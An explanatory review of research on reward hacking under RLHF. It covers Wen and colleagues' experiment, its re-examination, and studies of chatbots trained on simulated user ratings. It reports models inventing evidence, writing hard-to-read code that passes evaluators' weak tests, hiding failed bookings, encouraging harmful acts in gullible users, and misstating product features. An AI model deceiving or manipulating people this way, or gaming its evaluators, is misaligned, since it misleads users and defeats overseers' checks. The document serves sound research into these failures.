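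The programmers were also more cautious than the readers. When training led them to accept a wrong program, they mostly gave it 75% confidence, while the readers more often gave wrong answers 100%. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare a program free of bugs. Yet full confidence paid more on average, even for a guess. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, an incorrect one earned $1 and $2 respectively, and "unsure" always earned $2. With a 60% chance of being right, an evaluator could expect $5.80 at full confidence and only $3.20 at 75%. Evaluators who chose 75% were giving up money, either because they had real doubts or because they hadn't worked out the odds.

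### A program that passed its evaluator's tests

One pair of programs shows how an evaluator could prefer the worse of two wrong solutions. The problem gives an array of 1s and −1s and a list of queries, each specifying a range of positions. For each query, the program must print 1 if reordering the whole array could make the numbers in that range add up to zero, and 0 if not. This is possible exactly when the range has an even length and the array contains enough of each number to fill half of it.

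The starting model's program sorted the array and compared the numbers at the two ends of the stretch. If they were opposites, it printed 1 without ever checking whether the length was even. The comparison was in a short function named "check", which Wen and colleagues report made the error easy to locate. The program passed 58.3% of the problem's full set of tests.

The trained model's program had no separate functions. It sorted the queries, kept a running total, and worked through both with nested loops. The evaluator put more effort into testing this program, which passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

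Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, published this problem with two worked examples. Following the two programs by hand through those examples gives these results:

| Array | Stretch | Right answer | Starting model's program | Trained model's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1, 1, 1, −1 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
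| −1, 1, 1, 1, −1 | 2 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, 1, 1, 1, −1 | 3 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1, 1, 1, −1 | 2 to 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, 1, 1, 1, −1 | 1 to 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The trained model's program prints 0 every time, so anyone who ran the first example and compared the output with the right answer would have rejected it. But an evaluator who tested only the last stretch would have rejected the starting model's program and accepted this one. Wen and colleagues do not publish the evaluator's tests for this pair. Their screenshot of the interface shows a different problem without any worked examples, so evaluators may have had to make up their own tests and work out the right answers. If so, this evaluator lacked a reliable example, which has little to do with programming skill.

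The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could often pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit human tests. A simpler explanation also fits the results. Training rewarded programs for passing easy tests, and the evaluators then wrote easy tests.

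### Code that is harder to read

An evaluator who can follow a program's logic doesn't have to rely on tests. Wen and colleagues therefore measured how readable the wrong programs were. They counted helper functions, small named pieces of code that each do one job. They also computed cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. Code that runs straight from top to bottom scores 1, and each loop or condition adds to the score. After training, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and higher complexity.

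In another pair, the problem was to decide whether two parallel lines could cover a set of points. The starting model's program was clearly structured, and the evaluator saw that it left out a condition without running it. That program passed 58.1% of the full set of tests. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but its control flow was so complicated that the evaluator turned to testing it, and it passed all three of the evaluator's tests. Unreadable code thus pushed evaluators from reading programs to testing them, and the training reward had simulated only the testing.

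It is less clear why training made the code harder to read. The two-test rule did not measure readability, so it did not directly reward either clear or unclear code. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the training set-up, which cut off long problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, may have favoured dense code.

### Fewer of the slips that checkers look for

The evaluators, who were experienced programmers, often began by looking for code likely to fail in unusual cases, such as a line that reads past the end of a list. This quickly exposed many of the starting model's errors. For example, one of its programs, for a problem about shuffling cups, looked up the next item without checking that there was one. The trained model's program for the same problem had no such line, and it passed both of the tests the evaluator wrote.

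The shortcut can lead evaluators to the right verdict for the wrong reason. In one problem, people queue to buy 25-ruble cinema tickets, each with a single 25-, 50- or 100-ruble note. The program must decide whether the clerk, who starts with no money, can give everyone change. The starting model's program looked at the notes of the previous two customers, even for the first person in the queue. Wen and colleagues write that this would cause an out-of-bounds error, and the evaluators rejected the program on that basis. But in Python, a position just before the start of a list usually refers to an item at the end of it, so the program would have kept running with the wrong customer's note. The program was still wrong, because whether the clerk can give change depends on all the notes in the till, not only the last two.

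The trained model's program checked that an earlier customer existed before looking two places back. It passed all five of the evaluator's tests but was wrong. It counted the clerk's 25-ruble notes but subtracted only one when a customer paid with 100 rubles. Suppose the customers pay with 25, 25, 25, 100 and 50 rubles, in that order. The clerk has to give all three 25-ruble notes to the fourth customer and has no change for the fifth, but the program still counts two notes and prints "YES".

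Finding this error requires no advanced knowledge of programming, but the evaluator must ask what the clerk has left after giving change for a large note, then test a queue that continues beyond that point. A more experienced engineer might be more likely to do this. The evaluators' habits were suited to catching the errors that untrained models and student programmers commonly make, and training had made those errors rarer.

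### Rewarding programs for passing every test

As in the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained another model on correctness, rewarding a program only if it passed every APPS test for its problem. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the two-test reward. Evaluators also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

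Both rewards in this comparison came from running the program on tests, and they differed in how many tests it had to pass. This makes the comparison cleaner than the one for reading, where the new reward also stopped depending on the model's argument. The results suggest that a more thorough check during training can prevent much of the damage, even if the people who later judge the programs are no more skilled. Developers can often make the check more thorough for code by writing more tests, but few other kinds of answer allow this.

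### What stronger programmers might catch

Wen and colleagues do not report separate results for the evaluators who had taken part in competitions. An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests how much ability and time could matter. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, asked 30 student programmers to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for contest problems. Eleven were experts who could solve hard problems on LeetCode, a practice website, and six of them had won medals at national or international olympiads in informatics. The other 19 could solve medium problems but rarely hard ones.

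Working without help, the experts repaired 56.7% of the programs and the others 30%. The experts spent at least 68 minutes on this and the others at least 74. Repairing a program is harder than judging it, since one failed test is enough to show that a program is wrong, but these times still suggest that ten minutes is short for problems of this kind. The gap between the groups also shows that ability matters a lot among student programmers. We can't infer from it whether training a model on approval would have narrowed that gap, because nobody had trained GPT-4 on these programmers' approval.

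The repair study also tested the effect of readability. The researchers had a language model split each faulty program into simpler pieces, one for each subtask, and checked that the new version gave the same outputs on the tests. The experts repaired 90% of these rewritten programs and the others repaired 63.3%. Both groups gained about 33 percentage points, so even olympiad-level programmers depended on how the code was organised. This makes it more plausible that the tangled code in the RLHF experiment hid errors, and that it would hide some from better programmers too.

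Senior engineers have other advantages that neither study measured. They have seen more kinds of failure, and they can spend longer on a program that matters. They can also send back code because it is hard to follow, whereas the ten students could only say how likely a program was to be correct. A reviewer who sent back hard-to-follow code would have stopped some of the trained model's programs without finding a bug. Wen and colleagues have published the trained code model on a page titled *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, so other researchers could give its programs to professional engineers and measure how many of the errors they catch.

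## The re-examination of the 2024 experiment and its authors' reply

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally planned to build on Wen and colleagues' published code by replacing human feedback with feedback from an AI system, not to check the 2024 experiment. Fluri was then an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley. When they re-ran the reading experiment, the trained models behaved so oddly that the three researchers searched the code for a cause. They sent their first results to Wen in late 2024 and more in June 2025. They posted their findings on LessWrong, a discussion forum, on 1 December 2025, and a version later appeared among the 2026 blog posts of the conference that had accepted the original paper.

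They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They doubt that the experiment shows how strongly the incentive acts when a developer trains a model on paid raters' judgments in the usual way. Other researchers had read the experiment as evidence about this usual kind of training. For example, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how a model's behaviour depends on its reward, uses the results for the general reward model to illustrate a "performance illusion" inherent in standard RLHF.

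### A model that saw a tenth of each passage

The odd behaviour was that each retrained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B to 88.5% of the questions, which they had not known.

A model that always answers B is right about half the time if the options are in random order. Its accuracy does not measure how well it reads, and it would argue for B whatever the question. However, the 98% figure comes from the retrained models, and Chandna and colleagues do not report which letters the models in the human study gave. The 2024 paper prints some of the trained models' arguments for A and some for B, but Wen and colleagues had trained two reading models with human-derived rewards, so each could still have had a favourite letter.

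A likely reason for this habit is that the code kept only the first 482 tokens of each passage, or roughly 360 words out of an average of 3,700. The longer passages had to be shortened because Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, but that is 8.5 times the limit in the code.

To estimate how many questions the model could still have answered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full passage, the shortened passage, the question and the two options. They asked it which option was correct and whether the shortened passage was enough to show this. According to the forum version of *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, GPT-4o judged the shortened passage insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. It could do the task with the full passage, choosing the correct option for 95% of the training questions and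 92% of the validation questions. Chandna and colleagues do not report comparing its judgments of the shortened passages with a person's. They also told it to accept a shortened passage only if it settled the question unambiguously, so a passage that made one option more likely without settling the question counted as insufficient.

At face value, these figures leave little room for improvement over the starting model's score of about 52%. A model that answered every answerable training question correctly and guessed the rest would score 11.4 + 88.6/2, or about 56%.

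Chandna and colleagues conclude that the model learned to be persuasive because it could not learn to be right. An appendix to the 2024 paper suggests that this is too strong, since correctness rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for choosing the correct option. If that run used the same shortened passages, which the paper does not specify, the model found useful information in the opening of the passage or the wording of the options. The shortened passages limited how far correctness could rise, but they don't explain why it did not rise when the reward came from a reward model.

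### Reward models that never saw the passage

A better explanation is that neither reward model could determine whether an answer was correct. Each received the question, the two options, and the language model's answer and argument, but not the passage. Without the passage, a reward model can favour arguments that resemble those people found convincing, but it can't check quotations. The invented statistics about open access could therefore receive a high reward as long as they looked like evidence.

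The task-specific reward model also did not have the full story when Wen and colleagues trained it on human judgments. Wen told Chandna and colleagues that this followed Khan and colleagues' study of debate, where the human judges had not seen the full story either. But in some conditions those judges read arguments for both options, and a tool marked which quotations really appeared in the story. Chandna and colleagues argue that without such help a reward model can judge only whether an argument sounds persuasive.

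The general reward model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users see the whole prompt they wrote. A developer using the model normally would have included the passage in the prompt. For this model, it is therefore harder to defend leaving the passage out on the grounds that doing so reproduced the human raters' situation.

Chandna and colleagues write that the paper never mentions these limits. This is not quite right, because a table of training data in the paper's appendix doesn't include the passage among the inputs to the task-specific reward model. But the table also omits the passage from the language model's input, although the code supplied part of it, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand. The table doesn't mention that the code shortened anything.

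The missing text may have mattered even before reinforcement learning began, because the table omits the passage from the earlier imitation stage too. If the model saw little or none of the text at that stage, it was learning to write arguments with quotations it could not copy. That would help explain why the starting model already made up evidence.

### Shortened problems and short programs

The code for the programming task also truncated the model's input to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues put the share of affected prompts at roughly 30% in one place and 35% in another. The model's output was also limited to 384 tokens, and some reference solutions in the APPS collection are longer than that.

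Either limit could help explain why the trained model's code was harder to read. A model that loses reward when its program is cut off may learn to write denser code, and one that isn't given the end of a problem may add branches for cases that the missing text might include.

Still, most programming prompts were complete. The reward came from running the program on two real tests, so a program had to get something right to earn it. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the flaws explained most of the effect on code. They also measured the released starting model's accuracy at 35%, close to the original figure, but did not repeat the reinforcement learning for this task.

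A further reason for doubt is that the programmers' false positive rate rose much less when Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing every test than when they used the two-test reward. If both runs had the same length limits, as seems likely, the limits alone can't explain the difference. They could still have made the two-test reward more harmful.

### Three training runs

Chandna and colleagues re-ran the reading experiment with the general reward model. They first kept the set-up as close to the original as they could, and again found that the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

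They then made several changes together. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full passage. Because it was too long for Llama 2, they switched to Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that accepts 128,000 tokens. They changed the original prompt, which had asked for an answer followed by an argument, to ask for the reasoning first. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt to resemble the one in Khan and colleagues' study. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model's answers were fairly evenly split between A and B.

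A separate training curve in their appendix rises from 36% to 70%. With only two options, 36% is well below chance, so the curve probably counts unfinished answers as wrong. Chandna and colleagues report that the model sometimes ran out of space before giving its answer, especially early in training.

Finally, they kept the new model and prompts but took the passage away from the reward model again and shortened it for the language model.

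| Run | Language model | Passage | Accuracy | Proxy reward up and accuracy down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | Llama 2 | Shortened for the language model, absent for the reward model | Fell slightly | Yes |
| All changes | Llama 3.1 | Full for both | 49% to 72% | No |
| Cuts restored | Llama 3.1 | Shortened for the language model, absent for the reward model | Stayed near chance | No |

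The last two runs differ only in access to the passage, so comparing them is the cleanest test of the flaws' effect. Access raised accuracy by roughly 20 points. We can't tell how much of this gain came from the language model being able to read the story and how much from the reward model being able to check the answer, because both models had the passage in one run and neither had it in the other.

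### What the run with the cuts restored implies

Chandna and colleagues state in their summary that the reward hacking was entirely due to the missing text. But their last run was missing the same text, and by their definition the reward hacking did not return. The missing text was therefore not enough to produce the original result, and either Llama 2 or the old prompts must have contributed.

They did not do the run that would have separated these two causes. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and they could do only one at a time. They argue that either answer would do little to support the original paper. If the newer model made the difference, the effect may not carry over to other models, and if the prompts did, making the setup slightly more realistic removes the effect. This is a reasonable argument that the result is fragile, but it differs from the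 argument in their summary.

The result also depends on the definition of reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues require accuracy to fall while the proxy reward rises, whereas Wen and colleagues require only that the proxy reward improves considerably and correctness does not. Under this broader definition, the run with the cuts restored could still count as reward hacking, because accuracy stayed near chance and, by Chandna and colleagues' account of their charts, the proxy reward rose. Chandna and colleagues' explanation would also fit the results better, since reward hacking would then be present in both runs with missing text and absent from the run with full passages.

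The broader definition also fits the 2024 results better. Correctness hardly changed with the task-specific reward model and barely improved on code, so a definition that required correctness to fall would exclude two of the study's three settings regardless of how the evaluators performed.

The new prompts are another complication because they describe a checker that marks each quotation as genuine or not, and instruct the reward model to distrust quotations that fail. If this checker was running when the cuts were restored, the reward model could have penalised invented quotations without seeing the story. That might be why the language model stopped exploiting the reward model in the old way, though Chandna and colleagues don't test this.

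Above all, none of these runs included human evaluators. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model must exploit its reward model before it can exploit people. That is true of the route Wen and colleagues proposed, but the remaining errors could become more convincing even if accuracy doesn't fall. In the run with all the changes, about 28% of answers were still wrong after training, and nobody measured how many of them a reader would accept.

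The improvement in accuracy would matter even if those errors were very persuasive. Suppose that readers accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training, as in the original experiment with the general reward model, and 70.2% afterwards. They would still accept fewer wrong answers, about 20 per 100 answers instead of about 24, because the model would give fewer of them. The false positive rate would have to reach 85% before readers accepted as many wrong answers as at the start. A developer might welcome that trade-off, although readers would be less likely to notice each remaining error.

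### The original authors' reply

The forum post, unlike the conference version, includes a reply from the 2024 paper's authors. Their main points are that shortening inputs is common, that withholding the passage imitates hurried evaluators, and that intention is a matter of degree.

On the first point, they note that popular software for reinforcement learning, including the library they used, shortens long inputs. They concede that leading AI companies can probably afford to train on long texts, but think many smaller companies can't. The claim about software is plausible, but it doesn't show that developers commonly train a model on questions when most of them have become unanswerable, which is what matters here. A company that shortened its documents this severely would find that accuracy stayed near chance, provided it had some correct answers to compare with. If it tracked only approval,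 it might not find out, and the 2024 result is most relevant to companies like that.

The defence of withholding the passage is stronger. People with little time can't check every claim against a long article, so a reward fitted to their judgments will partly reflect how an argument sounds. The study's readers had the passage and three minutes, yet did little better than guessing on the starting model's answers. A reward model without the passage may therefore not greatly exaggerate the limits of such a reader.

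But this account fits the details badly. The people whose judgments were used to train the task-specific reward model had no time limit, so hurry can't explain why they didn't check. The readers in the final study did have the passage, and some of them used it to reject irrelevant quotations. A rater who checks only one quotation in five still makes it riskier for the model to invent them, and this can add up over thousands of training questions. The reward models in the experiment could not provide even this occasional check.

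On whether the deception was intended, the reply describes the study as a "model organism", a term borrowed from biology for a system that researchers build to study a problem in it. Its authors say the flaws in the reward were part of the design, but they did not prompt, train or reward the model to deceive people. They also think the flaws in the reward models differ enough from the weaknesses of human evaluators that the deception of humans counts as unintended.

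The code contains no instruction to deceive, so their position holds up on the narrow question of whether the sophistry was intended. The starting model's preference for B was certainly not part of the design, since nobody had noticed it. Their position fits less well with how they presented the work in 2024, when they contrasted it with studies that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked" and wrote that their own effect emerged naturally from "standard, innocuous practices". If the flaws were deliberate, the practices were less standard than that phrase suggests, and if they were accidental, the unintended behaviour came from a faulty set-up. Either way, the experiment does not support the claim that ordinary, competent RLHF has this effect.

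The reply ends by suggesting that researchers study how details such as shortened inputs affect people's ability to judge the results. Chandna and colleagues' runs are a first step, but only for accuracy.

### Which findings survive

The flaws affected only the training, so the human judgments remain valid. Both groups of evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, though a fault in the training code can change the explanation for why those answers were persuasive. The flaws also don't invalidate the finding that the probe failed on Wen and colleagues' trained model.

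The claim about ordinary RLHF is now much weaker, particularly for reading. The reward models could not identify correct answers, and the language model usually lacked the text it needed. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points once Chandna and colleagues supplied the text and updated the set-up. They believe the flaws substantially inflated the effect, which seems right, although nobody has produced a corrected estimate. They did not re-run the task-specific setting, but the same text was missing there and the reward model was, if anything, worse.

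The re-examination weakens the programming result less, because its reward depended on real tests and about two thirds of its prompts were complete. However, this result was less certain to begin with, because it rested on ten evaluators and a rule that imitated human approval. It still provides moderate evidence that training a model to pass a weak check produces code that gets past similar checks by people.

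The re-examination shifts attention from evaluators' expertise to the information they can see. Access to the passage made the difference in Chandna and colleagues' last two runs, and a specialist who rated the arguments without it would have struggled too. It is unknown whether specialists who had the passage would have solved the problem, because neither the original study nor the re-examination trained a model on specialists' approval.

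### Later studies

By late 2026, nobody appeared to have published a replication of the 2024 experiment with human evaluators, or one that trained a current model in the same way. The most direct test would have readers judge answers from Chandna and colleagues' corrected model before and after training, under the original three-minute limit. Chandna and colleagues have published their code, so the test would mainly require readers' time. Giving a second group an hour per answer would also show whether the remaining errors depend on haste.

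The nearest later studies use AI judges. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that training against an AI judge taught models 7 to 19 wrong answers that the judge accepted for every 100 training questions. With a much stricter threshold for acceptance, the number fell to about one, but the models then withheld 20 to 44 answers they knew for every 100 new questions. This supports the basic mechanism, since the models learned errors that the judge accepted. It also shows a drawback of strictness that a false positive rate would not measure.

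*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), compared a standard judge with a deliberately weakened one. When a model's answer came with an opposing argument, the weakened judge became unreliable much more readily during training. This is some evidence that more capable training evaluators are harder to exploit, but the judges were software, and people may fail in other ways.

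*RLHS* (2025), which came out before the re-examination, describes an experiment on a different task, in which 200 people interacted with AI systems in an online-marketplace setting. Their satisfaction with a model trained on immediate feedback dropped significantly once they learned how things had turned out. A model trained on ratings given with hindsight scored better on both later satisfaction and measured benefit to the user. This adds to the evidence that immediate approval can be a poor training signal, but the participants were users judging a service, so the study doesn't show whether trained readers or programmers would catch more errors from a model trained without the flaws.

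## Models trained on the ratings of simulated users

A company can train a model on ratings from its own users instead of paying people to judge answers. These ratings are free, and satisfied users are good for business. But users often rate advice before they know how it turned out, and some reward advice that harms them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model learns from such ratings. A separate line of work, beginning with *RLHS*, studied chatbots that give shopping advice.

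In both lines of research, language models simulated the users whose ratings trained the chatbot. People took part only in the shopping research, where they tried out trained chatbots, checked the simulated ratings or labelled answers. Neither line of research compared experts with non-experts. The experiments are still relevant to expert checking because they show that a model can behave differently with different evaluators, and that an evaluator's verdict can change once the outcome is known.

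### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 130,000 opening situations. Llama replied to a sample of these, and a second copy of Llama took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In one of the four settings, GPT-4o-mini played the user because Llama was not realistic enough. The researchers labelled the top-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as good and the bottom sixteenth as bad, to imitate how few conversations users rate with a thumbs up or down.

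The researchers trained the model on these labels with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which makes replies labelled good more probable and replies labelled bad less probable. This method doesn't need pairs of answers or a separate reward model. They then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

The four settings were:

- **Therapy talk.** A user describes a temptation, such as gambling or theft, and wants encouragement to give in to it.
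- **Booking assistance.** A user asks the model to book a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- **Action advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- **Political questions.** A user reveals an opinion while asking about a political topic.

When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In the booking setting, users gave poor ratings to replies that mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to act as if it had never tried to book, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. This resembles Lang and colleagues' example of an assistant hiding a failed installation. Knowing more about travel would not help a user notice, because the error appears only in the tool's output.

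Bad behaviour also increased when Williams and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always fails, and users who take the harmful action in the advice setting always have a good experience. Williams and colleagues set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it would be.

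### A few vulnerable users among many

Many people with a gambling problem would give a bad rating to a chatbot that told them to keep gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users in therapy talk into "gameable" ones, who reward harmful encouragement, and others, who reward sound advice.

Before each conversation, the model received notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory function might store. The notes gave the user's name, age, job, history and character traits. Gameable users had traits that implied they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while the other users had traits that implied they made their own decisions.

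Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell. When Williams and colleagues gave a model trained on the 2% mixture two descriptions that differed only in the user's character traits, it answered one user responsibly and the other harmfully.

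A simple calculation shows when such targeting pays. Suppose that encouraging a harmful plan raises the rating by g if the user is gameable and lowers it by l if not. If the available clues make the probability q that the user is gameable, encouragement raises the expected rating when

q > l / (g + l)

If the gain and the loss are equal, q has to exceed 50%. When 2% of users are gameable, the odds against a user being gameable are 49 to 1 before any clue, so a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the others. The notes easily met this standard because Claude had written gullible traits for one group and independent traits for the other. Real users give weaker clues, so a model trained on their ratings would probably target gameable users less precisely.

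Williams and colleagues tested other clues in a population where half the users were gameable:

- In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from notes about gullibility, which may have made it more careful.
- In another, there were no notes and the opening messages of the two groups were hard to tell apart. The model struggled to distinguish them after one message but had no trouble after two.
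- In a third, both groups sent identical opening messages, so only their later replies could give them away. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

With an even split between the groups and equal gains and losses, a model can raise its average rating by encouraging users who show any clue that is more common among gameable users. These tests therefore don't show that a model could pick out 2% of users from faint clues. Williams and colleagues expect the 75% and 20% figures to depend on the share of gameable users.

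GPT-4o-mini judged whether replies were harmful, and in milder cases such as overspending it counted encouragement as harmful only if it had seen that the user was gullible. Part of the measured gap between the two groups in the 2% experiment may therefore come from the judge's scoring. But this can't explain the gap between 75% and 20%, because no gullible traits appeared in that version.

### What an expert would find when testing the model

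Suppose an addiction specialist tests the model trained on the 2% mixture by chatting with it. The specialist writes like an informed, independent person, so the model gives sound advice, and the specialist correctly approves it. The test misses the harmful behaviour even though every judgment is right. A false positive rate would not reveal the problem either, since the specialist saw no bad answers.

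More conversations of this kind would help only if the model sometimes treated the specialist as a gameable user. When gameable and non-gameable users sent identical opening messages, it treated non-gameable users this way fairly often. In that case, a tester who replied like a non-gameable user would have had an 89% chance of encountering at least one harmful conversation among ten. If the notes clearly identified the tester, even hundreds of conversations might include no harmful ones.

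The specialist could instead play a vulnerable patient. Clinical knowledge would help, because clinicians know how dependent or gullible patients tend to write, but it would give them no reason to test an arbitrary clue, such as the patient liking red.

Evaluators who read real users' conversations don't have to guess the clue. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 35 conversations has about an even chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 149 has a 95% chance. The harmful replies in therapy talk are easy to recognise, even for non-specialists. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to the lottery asked whether she could sell medication from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. But usually only the developer has real users' conversations, so outside evaluators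 would need access to them.

Standard automated tests did not reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and the scores often did not change after training, even when every simulated user was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the starting model.

The researchers also read the reasoning that the model wrote in a scratchpad hidden from the user. In it, the model nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. An attentive expert might notice this, but only in conversations with gameable users. Earlier research had found that such written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

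Paid raters are harder for a model to target than users. The model usually knows nothing about the rater who will see an answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. In Wen and colleagues' study, the model's answers were the same whichever evaluator read them. Williams and colleagues point out that raters who chat with the model during training are an exception, because their messages reveal something about them. If specialists rated answers this way alongside ordinary users, a model might learn to give sound answers to people who write like specialists and pleasing ones to everyone else. Nobody in either line of work tested this, but the possibility is a reason to have specialists rate conversations that other people started.

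### Attempts to prevent the behaviour

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix standard safety-training data into every round, which had little effect on therapy talk even when this data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model was safer than it was.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a detailed list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

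In therapy talk and political questions, the conversations that passed the filter were much less harmful than the model's average output, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases among them. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking. Users are likely to discover a false claim when they arrive without a ticket, but they may never realise that a chatbot talked them out of a trip because its booking tool was broken.

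Training favoured whatever the filter let through, as with the polished errors in the invented example at the start. The filter saw the tool's output, and its instructions warned that hiding an error from the user was deception, so it did not lack information. But the filter was GPT-4o-mini, a small model even in 2024, and a stronger model or a human specialist might have recognised the steering. Williams and colleagues did not vary the filter's ability, so the experiment can't show how much a more capable filter would have helped.

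### Shopping advice rated before and after the outcome

The shopping experiments in *RLHS* concern an error that any customer could recognise after a purchase. A customer chooses among three products and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot has a table listing eight features of each product, some marked "not specified". The customer can't see the table and has to ask the chatbot about the products.

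The researchers scored how much the customer benefited. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and chose between conversations with two shops' chatbots. In the ordinary version, it chose right after the conversations. In the hindsight version, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it first decided what to buy and learned from a simulation whether the product met the customer's requirement, then chose between the conversations.

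When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on immediate choices, simulated satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average benefit fell to −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that did not meet their requirement. Training with hindsight resulted in satisfaction of 0.41 and an average benefit of 0.18.

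In the human study, each of the 200 participants asked one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B about product features and prices, then decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service, and then buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate choices | Chatbot trained on choices made with hindsight |
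|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, although the one trained on immediate choices gave much worse advice. Their early ratings of that chatbot had no significant correlation with how much they benefited. The correlation was significant for the other chatbot, so early satisfaction was a better guide to benefit when the advice was honest.

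The study found that people did better with the hindsight-trained chatbot, but it did not include the model from before training, so the evidence that ordinary training made the advice worse comes from simulated customers. To check how well these matched people, the researchers had 30 participants judge each of ten scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer in all ten, which is still compatible with a true agreement rate of about 74%. Comparing majorities is also a weak test of whether the simulation matches unusual users, such as the 2% whom Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit.

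### A measure of indifference to truth

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether training had confused the same shopping chatbots about the products or only changed what they told customers. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech without regard for the truth.

For each statement, the researchers estimated the model's belief p by asking it privately whether the statement was true and recording the probability it gave to "yes". They also recorded its claim y to the customer, as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The Bullshit Index is

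1 − |correlation between p and y|

An index near 0 means that the model's claims depend closely on its beliefs, and an index near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives four statements probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. If it claims that only the first two are true, its index is 0.01. If it also claims that the third is true, the index rises to 0.35. If it claims that only the last two are true, the index is 0.01 again, because a consistent liar's claims also depend on its beliefs. The index therefore measures the model's indifference to its beliefs, and the sign of the correlation distinguishes honesty from lying.

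After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The chatbot, Llama-3-8B, also told customers more often that the product had the required feature. When its table left the feature unspecified, it made this claim 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the table showed that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

Liang and colleagues tested equal numbers of cases in which the feature was present, missing or unspecified. When the chatbot claimed that a product had the feature, the claim matched the table 73% of the time before training and 39% afterwards. A chatbot that always said yes would be right 33% of the time, so after training a customer learned almost nothing from being told that a product had the feature.

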